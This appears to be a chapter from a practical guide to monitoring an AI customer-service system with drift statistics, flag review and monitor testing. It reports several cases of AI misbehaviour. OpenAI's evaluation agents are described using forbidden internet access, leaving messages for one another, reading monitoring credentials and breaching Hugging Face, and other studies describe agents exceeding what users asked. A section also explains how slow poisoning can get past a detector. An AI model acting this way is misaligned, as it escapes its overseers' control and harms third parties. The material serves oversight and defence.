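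The CUSUM did better than the CDC's C1 and C2 rules in all 12 scenarios. In one with an average of 90 cases, a large seasonal cycle and outbreaks that peaked at 22.5 extra cases, C1 and C2 detected about 25 to 35 per cent of outbreaks. The CUSUM with the longest baseline detected nearly 80 per cent of the longest outbreaks. When C1 and C2 did detect an outbreak, they were sometimes a day or two faster than the CUSUM.

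The results also show absorption. Among the largest outbreaks in that scenario, C1 missed more long ones than short ones, because when it missed an outbreak at first, the early days of that outbreak soon entered the reference for the later days. The two-day gap in C2 prevented much of this.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adding up deviations, because the methods differed in other ways. C1 and C2 used 7 days of data, while the best CUSUM used 56. It also worked on forecast errors. Each day, a regression fitted a straight line and, where needed, day-of-the-week effects to the recent data, predicted the current count and passed the difference to the CUSUM. For a straight line fitted to n days, the standard deviation of that difference is

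σ√((n + 2)(n + 1) / (n(n − 1)))

The standard deviation of the forecast error is only 4 per cent more than the ordinary variation σ with a 56-day baseline, but 31 per cent more with a 7-day one. A CUSUM with a 7-day baseline did about as well as the CDC's rules, so much of the 56-day CUSUM's advantage came from its longer record. Fricker and colleagues therefore also tested a single-day threshold on the same 56-day forecast errors. It still missed many more outbreaks than the CUSUM, which suggests that adding up deviations also helps, at least when trouble builds over several days.

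The study is not evidence for a frozen reference either, because its regression baseline moved forward every day. The regression also predicted trends as well as levels, so a steady rise, which scores 1.76 against a trailing mean, would produce almost no forecast error once it filled the baseline. This helps when monitoring a seasonal disease, but it would make a slowly worsening AI system even harder to notice.

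### When a frozen reference goes out of date

A frozen reference detects slow change but can't distinguish a fault from a legitimate change in demand. In *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh*, Zhu and Chang (2026) ran a simulated decision-making system at three levels of demand. They froze their drift detector's reference at the middle level, then tested the detector on 45 batches of data with no planted fault.

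| Demand | Batches with an alarm |
|---|---|
| Lower than in the reference | 15 of 15 |
| Same as in the reference | 0 of 15 |
| Higher than in the reference | 14 of 15 |

The detector raised an alarm on 29 of 45 fault-free batches, a false-alarm rate of 64 per cent if alarms are taken to indicate faults. All 29 alarms were on batches that did not match the reference, so they were correct in the sense that the data had changed. Zhu and Chang therefore treat an alarm as a signal to renew the reference rather than as evidence of a fault.

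The pattern is clear, but the study is small and entirely simulated. Zero false alarms in 15 batches is consistent with an actual rate as high as 18 per cent. The researchers didn't test whether renewing the reference helps, because their renewal step reused the original data and so couldn't change anything.

The mail-order company would have the same problem in December, when a baseline count frozen in September would put the CUSUM over its limit every day. Shares and rates are safer to freeze than totals because they depend less on demand. Limits on totals can be recalculated for the reasons NIST lists, such as a major change to the process or at least 30 new values without any known change.

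A company that renews its reference automatically every three months will still absorb a slow rise, but in larger steps. Before each renewal, it should compare the new reference with the old one and require someone to explain any difference. If handovers averaged 10 per cent in January and 13 per cent in April, staff should find out why before accepting 13 per cent as normal.

No single renewal schedule is always best. Poenaru-Olaru, Karpova and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your Anomaly Detector Ready for Change?*, tested machine-learning detectors on website traffic and server data. They compared models they never retrained with models they retrained regularly, either on all past data or only on recent data. The table gives results for the website traffic, where they retrained weekly. The F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, combines the share of flags that mark real anomalies with the share of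 real anomalies flagged.

| Detector | Never updated | All past data | Recent data only |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM-AE, a neural network that learns to reproduce normal data | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| SR, which looks for unusual values in a transformed series | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.19 |

Retraining on recent data helped the first detector and hurt the second. The researchers also tried retraining the neural network only when a separate test detected drift. With recent data, this gave 0.41, better than never updating but worse than the weekly schedule. The traffic records covered two months at most, and critics have questioned the labels in such datasets, so the differences are only a rough guide. Still, they suggest a company should try an update schedule on its own past data before adopting it.

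### Tests that allow for expected shifts

Some newer tests can allow for a change the company expects. They build on conformal test martingales, which work like a running bet against the claim that nothing has changed. The program starts with a capital of 1 and each day calculates p, the share of all days so far, including the current one, with a value at least as high as the current day's. It then multiplies the capital by 0.5/√p, so the capital grows on days with unusually high values and shrinks on ordinary days. If the days are interchangeable, the multiplier averages no more than 1, and the chance that the capital ever reaches 100 is at most 1 per cent, however long the test runs.

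That is a stronger guarantee than an average run length, but it makes detection slower. During quiet periods the capital typically shrinks by almost a fifth a day, so after a quiet month it may need to grow about 30,000-fold to reach 100. Restarting the bet regularly solves this but gives up the lifetime guarantee.

A weighted version counts past days according to how common their type should be from now on. Suppose one of the company's last 28 days was a sale day, and it now plans a sale on one day in four. Sale days get a weight of (1/4)/(1/28) = 7, and other days get (3/4)/(27/28) = 0.78. The next sale day brings more requests than any past day except the earlier sale. Without weights, p is 2/29, or 0.07, and the capital nearly doubles. With weights,

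p = (7 + 7) / (7 + 27 × 0.78 + 7) = 14/35 = 0.4

and the capital shrinks. More frequent sales no longer count as evidence of a problem, but a sale day with unusually many requests for a sale still can.

In this example, a single past sale day carries a fifth of the total weight, and one day is far too little evidence to rely on. Weights can also hide a fault if the company derives them from data that already contain it. The method is better suited to systems that handle thousands of separate cases than to a monitor with one value a day. For the mail-order company, shares and separate references for sale days achieve much the same result with less effort.

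### Drift that somebody causes on purpose

Anyone who can influence the daily figures can also use absorption deliberately, even without access to the monitor. In this attack, which security researchers call poisoning, the attacker feeds a detector slightly unusual data, waits until such data count as normal, and then goes a little further.

Suppose refunds average $900 a day with a standard deviation of $90, and a group of fraudsters discovers that the AI system approves small claims too easily. Each day they claim $10 more than the day before. After 200 days, daily refunds reach $2,900, still below the fixed limit of $3,000, and the group has taken $201,000. The rise alone never scores more than about 2 against the trailing window. A CUSUM with a frozen reference, k = 0.5 and h = 5 would flag the rise around day 14, after a loss of $1,050.

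A more careful group could stay close to the frozen mean. If it took an extra $22.50 a day, a quarter of a standard deviation, the CUSUM would raise a flag after 140 days on average, and the loss by then would be about $3,150. The frozen reference limits how much the group can take before somebody looks, but it can't prevent the fraud.

Attackers can also widen the spread instead of raising the mean, for example by alternating high and low days until a large theft no longer stands out. The median and the median absolute deviation (MAD) resist this until about half the window is affected. Comparing the window's centre and spread with the frozen reference once a month also helps, because the daily score doesn't show whether either has moved.

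The frozen reference then becomes the obvious target for tampering. Neither the AI system nor the people whose work the monitor measures should be able to renew the reference, remove days from the window or restart a series. At the mail-order company, a manager who doesn't handle refunds could approve those changes. The program could also keep every old reference so that an auditor can compare the current one with the first.

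## Reviewing a flagged day

The mail-order company can expect about 22 flags a year, of which roughly one will mark a real problem. The person reviewing the flags has to find that one, and after a long run of false alarms will expect the next flag to be false too.

### What the notice shows

Suppose the monitor flags Monday, October 5. By now the company has a month of records and uses a 28-day window with a two-day gap. Staff remove days with known causes, so the score uses the mean and standard deviation, with a threshold of 2.82. On Tuesday at 9 a.m. the reviewer on duty opens this notice:

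| Item | Content |
|---|---|
| Series and value | Requests answered on Monday: 431 |
| Expected range | 372 to 428 |
| Window | September 5 to October 2, 28 days, none removed |
| Previous seven days | 392, 406, 388, 400, 416, 392, 406 |
| Score | 3.1; about one ordinary day in 200 is this far from the mean |
| Other five series | All within their ranges |
| Recorded changes since Friday | New model version for half of all customers, from midnight on Monday |

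The range is the mean of 400 plus or minus about 28, which is 2.82 times the standard deviation of 10. Seeing the range next to Monday's value lets the reviewer see that Monday only just crossed the limit. The reviewer can use the window dates to check whether an earlier fault has distorted the comparison, and the previous seven days to see that requests rose suddenly rather than gradually.

The notice should not suggest a cause that nobody has checked. At midnight the program has compared one number with 28 others and has not read any requests, so "increase due to new version" would be a guess, and a reviewer who trusts the program might not investigate further. The notice can list recorded changes as long as it lists all of them, with dates and no comment. For a similar reason, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested permission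 prompts that described an AI agent's action without recommending approval. The notice should also omit labels such as "critical", because distance from the mean doesn't measure harm.

A notice can also contain too little information. In 31 of the 290 reports analysed in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a paper on AI agents' access to files, users had to approve a command without seeing what it would do to their files. But *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that more transparency does not always make oversight easier. A short notice with a link to the day's cases seems the best compromise.

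### Six steps, worked on one Monday

The review starts with the cheapest checks:

1. Check the data for missing records, duplicates and test messages.
2. Look for a known cause, such as a holiday, a sale, a price change, a late shipment or a software release.
3. Break the total down by customer, task and model version, and compare each part with its usual level.
4. Read a sample of the underlying cases, including what the AI system did as well as what it wrote.
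5. Decide what to do about the operation and about the day's place in the window.
6. Record the finding, the evidence and the decision.

On Tuesday the data are sound. Every source has written its closing record, all 431 requests have different identification numbers, and the mail server's count matches.

The calendar shows no holiday, sale or price change, so the new model version is the remaining candidate. Its release on the same day doesn't prove that it was the cause, because releases are frequent and most do no harm. A cause should also explain the size and direction of the change. Before the release, the company recorded that it expected tool calls to fall slightly and requests to stay the same, so the release would explain the 31 extra requests only if something went wrong with it.

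The reviewer then breaks the total down.

| Part of the total | Usual daily level | Monday |
|---|---|---|
| Order tracking | 160 | 163 |
| Returns and refunds | 100 | 128 |
| Product questions | 90 | 91 |
| Other tasks | 50 | 49 |
| First message of the day from a customer | 360 | 363 |
| Repeat message from the same customer | 40 | 68 |

Nearly all of the increase is in returns and consists of repeat messages. The old version received 181 first messages and 21 repeat messages, while the new one received 182 and 47. No customer wrote more than three times, so one persistent person can't be responsible.

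Anyone who compares enough groups will find one that stands out by chance, so the company should choose its breakdowns in advance and check how surprising the result is. If both versions were equally good, each of the 68 repeat messages would be equally likely to go to either, so the new version would receive 34 on average, with a standard deviation of √(68 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 4.1. It received 47, which is 3.2 standard deviations above that average and hard to attribute to chance.

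Next the reviewer reads 20 of the 47 repeat messages, chosen at random, along with the log of each case. In 12 of them, the customer had asked to return something and the AI system had promised to email a shipping label. The logs show that it closed these cases without ordering one. The problem did not show up in the daily sample of 40 replies because the replies themselves read well.

The breakdown made this much easier to find. If 12 of 20 is typical, about 28 of the 47 messages concern a missing label. A random 20 from the whole day would have contained one or two of them on average and, about one time in four, none. More generally, if a share q of cases has a fault, then

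chance that n random cases include at least one = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

When the breakdown shows nothing, a random sample is still the best choice. However, a fault that affects 14 per cent of cases will be missing from a random sample of 20 about 5 per cent of the time, so a clean sample of that size can't rule out a much rarer fault.

A search of the log finds 34 return cases that the new version closed without a label, including some from customers who haven't complained yet. The reviewer moves everyone back to the old version, which she has the authority to do, and asks staff to send the 34 labels. Monday and Tuesday both stay out of the trailing window, because the fault was still present for part of Tuesday. On Thursday she will check that Wednesday's repeat messages were back to about 40.

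Most reviews don't find a clear cause. If the data are sound, no known cause fits, the increase is spread across all groups and 20 random cases look fine, the reviewer records "no cause found" and keeps the day in the trailing window.

### When most alarms are false

Experiments show that people answer fewer alarms when most are false, and that being able to check an alarm largely prevents this. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four experiments with 256 participants in a simulated chemical plant. Participants did arithmetic to order supplies while a second system inspected about six containers a minute and turned on a red light when it classified one as faulty. They had five seconds to respond. Between 10 and 90 per cent of the alarms were true, depending on the group, and participants knew their own group's figure.

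In the first experiment, 56 students had no way to check an alarm. The group for whom 10 per cent of alarms were true ended up answering only about 16 per cent of alarms, whereas the groups with 70 or 90 per cent true alarms answered nearly all. Of the 35 participants for whom at most half the alarms were true, 16 ignored more than nine tenths of the alarms.

Ignoring them made sense under the rules of the game, because the penalty was two points for either a missed fault or a needless response. But for the mail-order company, a missed problem costs far more than a needless check.

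In the second experiment, 80 other students could check the underlying data, which took about eight seconds and interrupted their other work. Even when only 10 per cent of the alarms were true, they checked most of them, and 98 per cent of their decisions about alarms were correct. Checking reduced the amount of arithmetic they did, and in the groups where at most half the alarms were true, participants completed 19 per cent fewer orders than their counterparts in the first experiment. Lengthening each check to 14 seconds changed little, but when participants also had a third task and only 10 per cent of the alarms were true, 3 of 12 ignored more than 90 per cent of them. A company therefore has to give reviewers quick access to the cases and time to read them.

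People who check only some alarms may do worse than those who check all or none. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students alarms that were true 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the time. About 90 per cent of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms. If a person can't tell true alarms from false ones, answering a quarter of them catches only a quarter of the real problems. A reviewer at the mail-order company who did this would investigate one flag in 20. Since the monitor flags about one real problem a year, the company would discover about one every 20 years.

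Manzey and colleagues found less matching, as most of their participants answered either nearly all alarms or nearly none. Driving research is also mixed. According to *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, some simulator studies found that drivers followed warnings about equally often even when false-alarm rates differed. All this evidence comes from alarms that arrive within seconds or minutes of each other. A reviewer who sees two flags a month won't tire in the same way, but has just as much reason to expect a false alarm.

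### Rare faults and quiet monitors

A reviewer who opens the cases may still overlook the fault. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage-screening task in which people missed four times as many targets when the share of bags containing one fell from 50 to 1 per cent. Trained radiologists and airport security staff show the effect too. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* gives two reasons. When targets are rare, people become less willing to report one, and they look at fewer objects before moving on.

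Not every study finds this. In *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, even novices were no more likely to miss rare lesions than common ones, possibly because the task was fairly easy. Reviewers may likewise catch rare problems that are easy to see, such as a customer's complaint about a missing label, but a wrong refund period in a fluent reply is harder to notice.

Remedies have mostly been disappointing. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven experiments in which Wolfe and colleagues tried, among other things, slower responses and pairs of searchers. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms. The mail-order company could easily do the same by giving reviewers a few old cases with known faults, followed by the answers, before they read the day's sample.

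The breakdown by group probably also helps. Messages about missing labels made up about 6 per cent of Monday's requests but 60 per cent of the reviewer's sample, so what she was looking for was common in the messages she read.

People can also trust a quiet monitor too much. In the plant simulation, a green light meant that the system had found no fault. When 7 per cent of green lights were wrong, participants with two tasks checked about 40 per cent of the green lights, and participants with three tasks checked about 9 per cent. Even when 28 per cent were wrong, the busier group checked only about 30 per cent. An unflagged day at the mail-order company is much more likely to be free of problems than those green lights were, so investigating every one would be wasteful. The company should still read its daily sample of 40 replies on unflagged days, even when staff are busy.

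### People overseeing AI agents

Recent studies of AI agents show that a person's approval can give little protection. Anthropic's programming assistant, Claude Code, can ask its user before it runs a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of these prompts. That doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless. Users also reject 39 per cent of the plans the assistant proposes, so they seem to scrutinise some requests.

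A controlled study gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and didn't tell them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which the software would never run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

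The 86 per cent approval of a plainly dangerous command is too high to dismiss, despite three reasons for caution. Anthropic published these results to justify making that automated check the default. The testers weren't working on their own projects, where they would have had more to lose, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

Yan found a similar weakness among people without a software background. In her experiment, 113 participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action let through 96 of 238 such actions, or 40 per cent. One of the seven was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would welcome. Excluding that call, participants still let through 32 per cent.

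Showing fewer prompts didn't solve the problem. Another group wrote standing rules beforehand for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They saw about 11 prompts instead of 18 but approved 67 per cent of the excessive actions that reached them. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision. The comparison is imperfect, because different rules led to different prompts and some participants were not randomly assigned to this group. Participants reported feeling highly in control under every arrangement, so a reviewer's confidence is poor evidence that a review works.

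*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) simulates reviewers who tire, and finds that sending them more cases can make the outcome less safe. Because the reviewers are simulated, the paper can't establish a safe number of flags, but it supports treating reviewers' attention as limited. The mail-order company's two flags a month are well within any plausible limit. The lesson of these studies for such a company is that a reviewer needs a question with a checkable answer. A reviewer can answer "Approve?" without looking at the cases, but has to open them to answer "Which customers wrote more often than usual, and why?"

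### OpenAI's alerts before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. People at OpenAI had seen signs of trouble weeks earlier. The table is based on the technical report OpenAI published in August.

| Date | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An internal team noticed forbidden internet access and agents leaving messages for one another | Similar activity continued in June |
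| June 27 | A monitoring tool raised an alert about network scanning | Responders traced it to a hacking evaluation; on-call staff advised that the evaluation need not stop |
| July 5 | An internal service had failed, and monitoring raised another alert | Responders found that someone had taken control of the service, shut it down and withdrew the agents' credentials; evaluations resumed on July 7 |
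| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not know |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced a security incident | OpenAI made contact the next day, as a customer asking about its own data |
| July 19 | The monitoring tool flagged unusual identity-related calls | Staff investigated, stopped the evaluations and on July 20 told Hugging Face that OpenAI's agents were probably responsible |

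The June 27 alert came two weeks before the breach, and responders correctly identified its source. But knowing the source of an activity doesn't show whether the activity is acceptable. A hacking evaluation could plausibly explain network scanning, and a new release could plausibly explain extra requests, but the reviewer still has to ask whether the evaluation or release should have had that effect.

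An internal team had seen the agents' message system in May, but as late as July 6 the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about it or understand its importance. A shared record of earlier findings would have let the July responders connect those findings.

Hindsight makes such a sequence look more obvious than it was. OpenAI accepts that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but the timeline doesn't include the alerts that staff rightly dismissed in those weeks. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, puts more of the blame on inadequate monitoring, which failed to alert the researchers running the evaluation. Both explanations can be true. Better monitoring might have warned more people, but the evaluation continued even after the June alert reached someone.

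OpenAI's monitors now check the reasoning that models write as they work, along with their actions. The company now aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of finding something concerning. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and those staff may end the experiment. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also building software to stop an evaluation when nobody responds, and is defining who may pause work, isolate systems and approve a restart.

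The most important change is that severe alerts now lead to a pause unless staff can show that nothing is wrong. In June, the evaluation continued because responders saw no need to stop it. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach, but it made that estimate after it knew what to look for.

### Closing a flag

A 30-minute limit on every flag would be excessive for the mail-order company, but the same four requirements apply at a slower pace. Each flag needs one named reviewer, with a deputy for absences, because a notice to a whole team lets everyone assume somebody else has read it. It also needs a deadline, which could be noon for daily requests, and a default for when the deadline passes. On October 6, the default would be to send the notice to the manager and move no more customers to the new version until someone closed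 the flag. This does little harm, because customers still get their replies.

Finally, every dismissal needs a written reason that another person could check. The table gives four that a reviewer might have written about Monday.

| Written reason | What a second person could do with it |
|---|---|
| "Looks normal" | Nothing |
| "Mondays are always busy" | Disprove it, since the Monday before had 392 requests |
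| "New version went live" | Ask why a new version should bring more requests |
| "No cause found; increase spread over all tasks; read 20 random cases, none wrong" | Repeat the breakdown, reread the cases and see what the sample could have missed |

The record should also contain the reviewer's name, the time, the original notice and any follow-up date. Completing it takes a few minutes for a false alarm. Once a month, someone other than the reviewer can reread the dismissals, looking especially for recurring reasons. If reviewers dismiss three flags in a month as "late shipment", either the shipments need attention or reviewers are using the phrase out of habit. When staff discover a fault another way, they can search for flags dismissed after it began and reopen them.

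A program should not use these dismissals to learn which flags to suppress. *Let the Agent Do It?* makes this point about permission prompts, where repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than trust. If a monitor raised its threshold after every dismissal, it would lose the most sensitivity where reviewers had paid little attention to the flags.

The records also belong where the AI system can't change them. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI's agents had read credentials for the monitoring tool that raised the alert. The mail-order company's system has no such abilities, but keeping the review log in a separate account costs nothing.

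## Testing the monitor before relying on it

If the mail-order company's monitor sends no notice for three months, there may have been nothing to flag, or the program may have stopped reading new data. The expected number of false alarms helps tell which. If the monitor checks six independent series and flags 1 per cent of ordinary days in each, the chance of no flags in 90 days is only 0.4 per cent (0.99 multiplied by itself 540 times), so the company should suspect the monitor. With a single series, the chance is 40 per cent, so three months without a notice is no cause for suspicion.

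Regular false alarms show that the program is running, but not that it would catch a real problem. The company has too few real problems to measure how often it would. At two a year, it would have ten after five years. If the monitor had caught six of them, its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 26 to 88 per cent, and the AI system would have changed many times in the meantime. The company therefore has to invent problems and add them to its past data.

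### Replaying the past

1. Rebuild each past day's figures as the program had them at midnight, without later corrections.
2. Run the monitor through the days in order and count the flags.
3. Add an artificial problem of a stated size, shape and length to a copy of the data, and run the monitor again.
4. Count the problem as detected if the second run flags one of its days and the first run did not.
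5. Move the problem to a new starting day and repeat, until it has started in every part of the record.
6. Report the share of problems detected, the days from start to first flag, and the time staff would need to review the flags from the first run.

A replay of past days should give the monitor only the information it would have had at the time. Suppose that Monday eventually has nine complaints, but only two had arrived by midnight. A replay that uses all nine will make detection look faster than it was. A replay also uses later information if it leaves out days that staff had not yet removed from the window. A company that overwrites its records can't run an accurate replay, so it should save a copy every night.

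### A spike, a step and a slow rise

To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that every past week had the same seven counts as the first worked example: 392, 406, 388, 400, 416, 392 and 406, from Monday to Sunday. Every 28-day window then has a mean of 400 and a standard deviation of √(2,400 / 27) = 9.4. The first run raises no flags, since Friday, the day furthest from the mean, scores only 1.7.

The company tests its daily score, which uses a two-day gap and a threshold of 2.82, and a CUSUM, which uses a frozen mean of 400, a standard deviation of 10, k = 0.5 and h = 5. It starts each problem once on each day of the week.

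| Artificial problem | Detected by the daily score | Detected by the CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| Spike: 30 extra requests on one day | 4 of 7, the same day | 0 of 7 |
| Step: 20 extra requests every day from the start | 7 of 7, on days 1 to 7 | 7 of 7, on days 3 to 5 |
| Slow rise: 1 more extra request each day | 0 of 7 | 7 of 7, on days 13 to 15 |

The starting day has to vary because the same spike can score differently on different days. On a Tuesday the spike raises the count to 436, which scores 3.8, but on a Wednesday the count reaches only 418, which scores 1.9. A company that tested the spike on just one Tuesday would think the monitor always catches it.

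The daily score flags every step on the first Friday and raises no other flags. By the second Friday, the window includes enough data from after the step to bring the score down to 2.5 or less. If the reviewer dismisses the first flag, only the CUSUM will raise another. The slow rise never scores above about 2.7, however long it continues.

Real weeks vary more than these, so a real test needs many more starting days. It would also produce false alarms: at a rate of 1 per cent a day, about two in a 200-day record of one series. At 20 minutes each, those would take staff about 40 minutes.

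### Three tests on disease data

Health researchers have used this procedure for years. In *Epidemic Surveillance Using an Electronic Medical Record*, they added a simulated influenza epidemic to a year of daily counts of respiratory infections from a veterans' health system in Maryland. They ran a version of C2 for 80 days with and without the added patients, then repeated the test with the epidemic moved to each of the other 51 weeks. They varied the rule for counting a patient as a case but kept the statistic the same.

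As well as delay and false alarms, the researchers measured caseload, the number of patients whose records somebody would have to check because of false alarms. With a caseload of 200 a year, a rule based on diagnostic codes detected the epidemic after 33 days. A stricter rule, which also required matching symptoms in the doctor's notes, detected it after 20 days. The stricter rule recognised slightly fewer of the true cases (75 per cent instead of 79), but 49 per cent of the patients it counted were true cases, compared with 31 per cent for codes alone. A broad rule that accepted either a code or matching notes recognised 97 per cent of cases, but it detected the epidemic later than codes alone because it also counted so many other patients. The mail-order company therefore has a reason to test whether counting only handovers caused by failed order lookups works better than counting all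 handovers. The simulated epidemic grew so large that almost any method would have detected it eventually, so the study is useful for comparing delays but provides little evidence about missed outbreaks.

*Evaluating and implementing temporal, spatial, and spatio-temporal methods for outbreak detection* (Mathes, Lall and colleagues, 2017) describes how New York City's health department tested detection methods on smaller outbreaks. The researchers made 300 copies of two-year records from the city's emergency departments and added one outbreak to each. Some outbreaks lasted a single day, some came from one source of infection and some spread from person to person. The researchers set every method to flag 5 per cent of ordinary days. The table gives the share of small and large outbreaks that three of the six citywide methods detected. Holt-Winters forecasts each day from weighted averages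 of the past level, trend and season.

| Outbreak | Holt-Winters, small / large | Modified C2, small / large | CUSUM, small / large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single day | 30% / 95% | 20% / 75% | 0% / 10% |
| One source, 3 to 15 days | 27% / 67% | 28% / 52% | 7% / 13% |
| Person to person, 15 to 32 days | 45% / 65% | 40% / 50% | 20% / 15% |

The paper's headline figures are much lower: 19 per cent of all outbreaks for Holt-Winters, 13 per cent for C2 and under 2 per cent for the CUSUM. They can't be averages of the detailed figures, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Holt-Winters ranks first and the CUSUM last in both sets.

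The CUSUM's poor result contradicts the simulations by Fricker and colleagues, in which a CUSUM with a similar baseline beat C2. Longer windows for C2 made no difference in New York, although they had helped in the study by Tokars and colleagues. The New York series averaged 144 to 793 visits a day, so they didn't have the very small counts that explained much of the earlier gain. Results like these don't transfer reliably even between hospitals, so the mail-order company has more reason to trust a test on its own records than a ranking based on someone else's.

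Noufaily and colleagues simulated both the background and the outbreaks, creating 16 kinds of series, with 100 versions of each, and adding outbreaks of four sizes. RAMMIE, a regression method from Public Health England, was more likely than Farrington Flexible to flag an outbreak at least once, and typically did so two or three days sooner. Farrington Flexible flagged more of the days within outbreaks and raised false alarms on 1.9 per cent of days without an outbreak, compared with 4.7 per cent for RAMMIE. RAMMIE's speed may therefore be partly due to its looser threshold.

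All three studies show that a method can do better than another on one measure and worse on a different one, and the two that varied the size of outbreaks found small ones much harder to detect. The studies also show that a company can't use an injection test to predict what share of its real flags will be true. That share was at most 6 per cent for every citywide method in New York, but at least 97 per cent for every method in the simulations by Noufaily and colleagues, who call their own figure uninformative. The shares depended on how many outbreaks the testers added and how they counted a correct alarm. In New York, each two-year record had one added outbreak and about 36 alarms counted as false, some of which were probably real outbreaks that nobody had labelled.

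### Does the best method depend on the data?

Noufaily and colleagues expected different methods to suit different series, but the ranking of methods hardly changed from one series to another. They advise users to choose a method by what matters most to them, such as early warning or few false alarms, and to use it everywhere.

*Experimental Comparison and Survey of Twelve Time Series Anomaly Detection Algorithms* (Freeman, Merriman and colleagues, 2021) tested methods on data such as server loads, advertising costs and share prices. It measured how well each method's scores separated anomalous points from normal ones, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A seasonal forecasting model scored close to 1 on one server's processor load but 0.52 on another series. A simple method that compares each value with the mean and standard deviation of a sliding window scored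 0.99 and 0.89 on the same two series.

The two findings are compatible because Noufaily and colleagues compared a few methods built for patient counts, while Freeman and colleagues compared very different methods on very different data. A company whose six series are all daily counts or shares can reasonably start with one method for all of them and look for exceptions in the replay.

### Trivial and mislabelled benchmarks

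A company could also choose a method by its results on published benchmarks, which are collections of series with marked anomalies. Wu and Keogh (2020), in *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, argue that the most popular benchmarks are unsuitable for this. They solved 316 of the 367 series in Yahoo's collection with a single line of code, which mostly checked whether the value had jumped by more than a certain amount. This shows that most of the anomalies were easy to find, although the code isn't a usable detector because they used the marked anomalies to fit its numbers to each series.

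Other series had wrong or debatable labels. A record of New York taxi demand has five labeled anomalies, including the city's marathon. Wu and Keogh attribute the marathon anomaly to that day's clock change. They also found at least seven more events that equally deserved a label, including Independence Day and a large protest. A detector that found only the unlabeled events would have scored zero. In some NASA series, more than half of the test data counted as anomalous. Yahoo's anomalies often came near the end of a series, so a program that always flagged the last point would have done well.

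Wu and Keogh recommended abandoning these collections and published a new one in which each series has exactly one anomaly. Other researchers accepted much, but not all, of the criticism. *Unsupervised Model Selection for Time-series Anomaly Detection* (2022) inspected one of the criticized collections, with data from 28 servers, and found most of its labels accurate. *Online Model-based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2024) agrees that most popular datasets are unsuitable, but notes that anomalies at the end of a series may be realistic because machines normally work first and fail later. *PaAno* (2026) considers Wu and Keogh's limit of one anomaly per series unrealistic.

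Scoring has been as much of a problem as the data. Many papers count a whole anomalous stretch as found if the detector flags any point in it. A program that flags 5 per cent of points at random would then get full credit for a 100-point stretch 99.4 per cent of the time. *Position* (2024) criticises this practice and reports that simple neural networks and linear methods outperformed many elaborate ones.

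Later work mostly agrees. Liu and Paparrizos, in *The Elephant in the Room*, assembled 1,070 checked series from 40 datasets. According to *Fault Detection in Solar Thermal Systems using Probabilistic Reconstructions* (2025), classical methods and simpler neural networks did better on these series than complex ones. *Strong Linear Baselines Strike Back* (2026) claims that ordinary linear regression on past values consistently beats recent deep-learning detectors while using much less computation. *A Comprehensive Forecasting-Based Framework for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) is a partial exception. Its tests used the Numenta collection, the source of the taxi data, and found that classical models often did better on strongly seasonal series but neural networks did better on nonlinear ones.

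This evidence supports starting with a simple monitor, although most series in these benchmarks are far longer than a few months of daily totals. The taxi labels also give staff a reason to read the records of days flagged in the first run before counting those flags as false.

### Problems nobody thought to add

Artificial problems resemble what their designers imagined, which may differ from real ones. The Maryland researchers assumed that doctors would record epidemic patients in the same way as other patients, and they admit that a real epidemic might look different or change how doctors write their notes. Even in Wu and Keogh's collection, most of the anomalies are artificial, according to *Is it worth it?* (2022). To make one, Wu and Keogh replaced a single step of a walker's right foot with a step of the left. Nine out of ten volunteers could find it by eye, but this doesn't show that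 real anomalies look like it.

The mail-order company can reduce this weakness by copying the size and shape of its own past faults. The missing return labels, for example, added about 28 repeat messages in a day, all to one model version. The company can also create an actual fault instead of inserting a made-up number into the data. Staff could disable order lookup in a test copy of the AI system, send it 400 old requests, and see which series change, which may include some they didn't expect. Neither test helps with faults that don't change any of the monitored series.

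### Checks after the monitor is in service

A replay tests the calculation, but a monitor can also fail because a log moves, a password expires or the notices go to someone who has left. The company can detect these failures by adding a seventh series of invented numbers with a large spike every Monday. If no notice about the spike arrives on Tuesday morning, something between the log and the reviewer has broken. The reviewer might not notice a missing message, so a separate program should check that the notice arrived and alert the manager if it didn't. The invented series has to follow the same route as the real ones, but its numbers must stay out of their trailing windows.

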